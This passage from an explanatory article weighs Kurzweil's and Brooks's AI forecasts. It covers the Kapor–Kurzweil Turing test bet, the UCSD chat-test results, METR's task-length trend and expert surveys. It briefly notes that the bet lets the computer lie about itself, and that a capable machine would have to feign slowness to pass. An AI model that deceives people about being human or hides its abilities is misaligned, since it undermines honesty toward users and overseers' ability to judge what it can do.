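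Brooks has added five predictions for the years to 2036. One is that robots' dexterity in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". This will be harder to grade than his older predictions because he doesn't say how dexterous a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong.

### The bet on the Turing test

Other people will judge one of Kurzweil's predictions, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against it in 2002. It was the first bet on the Long Now Foundation's website for long-range predictions. The stake is $20,000, and the winner chooses which charity receives it, with interest.

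Kapor argued that people's intelligence depends on having bodies, feelings and a lifetime of experience. He thought that a machine which had only read about these things would give itself away under close questioning. The two men agreed on rules that allow for such questioning:

1. Three judges each hold typed conversations with four candidates, a computer and three people. Each conversation lasts two hours, so the whole test takes 24 hours of interviews.
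2. At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The computer is allowed to lie, for instance by inventing a childhood. The people are not allowed to use AI to help them answer or to have electronic implants that make them more intelligent.

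The third rule is the most demanding because a computer that seemed human could still fail if the judges found two of the three people more human. Even a perfect imitation would sometimes fail by chance, just as one of the people must come last.

Language models have done well in shorter tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was which. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew Internet slang, and 36 percent of the time without those instructions.

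Some of this reflects how little a judge can learn in five minutes. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed for human in 23 percent of its conversations, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona. In two hours, a judge can teach the candidate a new game or return to something from much earlier in the conversation.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the extra time. If each judge independently takes the computer for a human with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

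3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.73, this is 82 percent. If two hours of questioning reduced p to 0.3, it would be 22 percent. The calculation covers only the second rule, and it treats the San Diego judges, who had to choose between two candidates, as if they had judged the machine alone. Still, it suggests that the bet depends mainly on whether a model can keep passing as human through two hours of questioning.

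Jones and Bergen did not follow the rules of the bet, so their result does not settle it. Kapor wins if no computer passes by the end of 2029. Kurzweil has already imagined losing in a film based on his 2005 book, in which his avatar Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor, who had bet only on 2029, would then win the money, but argued that his own view of the future would have been "essentially correct", since Kapor's criticism implied that Kurzweil was wrong by centuries.

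The same leniency would help Brooks. Human-level AI in 2031 would fit his 2008 suspicion that it would not come before 2030, and Kurzweil could also call his prediction of 2029 essentially correct. Their dates in 2008 were closer together than their reputations suggest, and did not differ by centuries until the answers they gave in 2017.

The Turing test is also an awkward measure of intelligence. A computer that knew far more than any person would have to hide this and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, because answering too well could give it away. A computer could pass and still be unable to plan a research project or tie a shoelace.

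### 2029 and 2045 seen from late 2026

AI systems have reached or passed human level on many tests. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Kurzweil predicted a broader kind of human-level AI for 2029, one that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do, including work that nobody has turned into a test with an answer key.

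METR, the non-profit that also studied research at Anthropic, tries to get closer to real work by measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on programming and research tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that the best model managed tasks of about an hour, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Getting there from one hour takes

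log2(167) = 7.4 doublings,

or a little over four years at that rate. The date would be the middle of 2029, which is remarkably close to Kurzweil's. At the faster rate that METR saw in 2024 and early 2025, a doubling about every four months, it would be the second half of 2027. By early 2026 the best models were well ahead of the slower trend, and METR was running short of tasks long enough to test them.

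A model that reached the target would still fail half of its month-long tasks, a rate employers would rarely accept from a person. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Work inside a company is messier, and OpenAI's agents, unaided, still failed at half-day research tasks more than half the time. None of these measurements includes physical work.

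Researchers' expectations have moved towards Kurzweil's, but in the largest survey their dates were still much later than his. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the 50 percent date was 2060.

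The wording of the question affected the answers here too. Some of the same group were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for the question about tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and the two questions ask for nearly the same thing. The survey is also three years old, and models have improved a great deal since. It shows how unsettled expert opinion was, but does little to establish a date.

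The forecasting site Metaculus uses a more concrete target. To count as the first general AI system in its question, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write working programs and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. In early 2022 the forecasters' median date was in the 2050s. It moved much earlier as language models improved, and in the past few years it has been in the early 2030s. The forecasters chose to take part, as did the conference-goers surveyed around 2008, but their median has moved much closer to Kurzweil's prediction, which he has not changed.

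Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In an interview with *The Guardian* that June, he said that 2029 now looked conservative, since Elon Musk expected human-level AI sooner. He said AI would match the most skilled people "in most respects" by 2029, but might still fall short in a few top skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, for a few years afterwards. The phrase "in most respects" leaves unclear how many skills AI could lack in 2029 without making the prediction wrong.

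Even if AI reaches human level in 2029, the Singularity might not follow in 2045. Grace and her colleagues asked their respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About three in ten thought the argument was probably right, and nearly half thought it was probably wrong. So far, research laboratories have measured some acceleration in their own work, but world output still takes more than twenty years to double.

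Kurzweil's route to 2045 also depends on nanobots, which he expects to link brains to outside computers in the 2030s. Within about ten years, robots with onboard computers would have to become small enough to fit through a capillary, safe, and able to communicate with neurons. If they do not, AI may still transform the world by 2045, but people will not have merged with it in the way he described.
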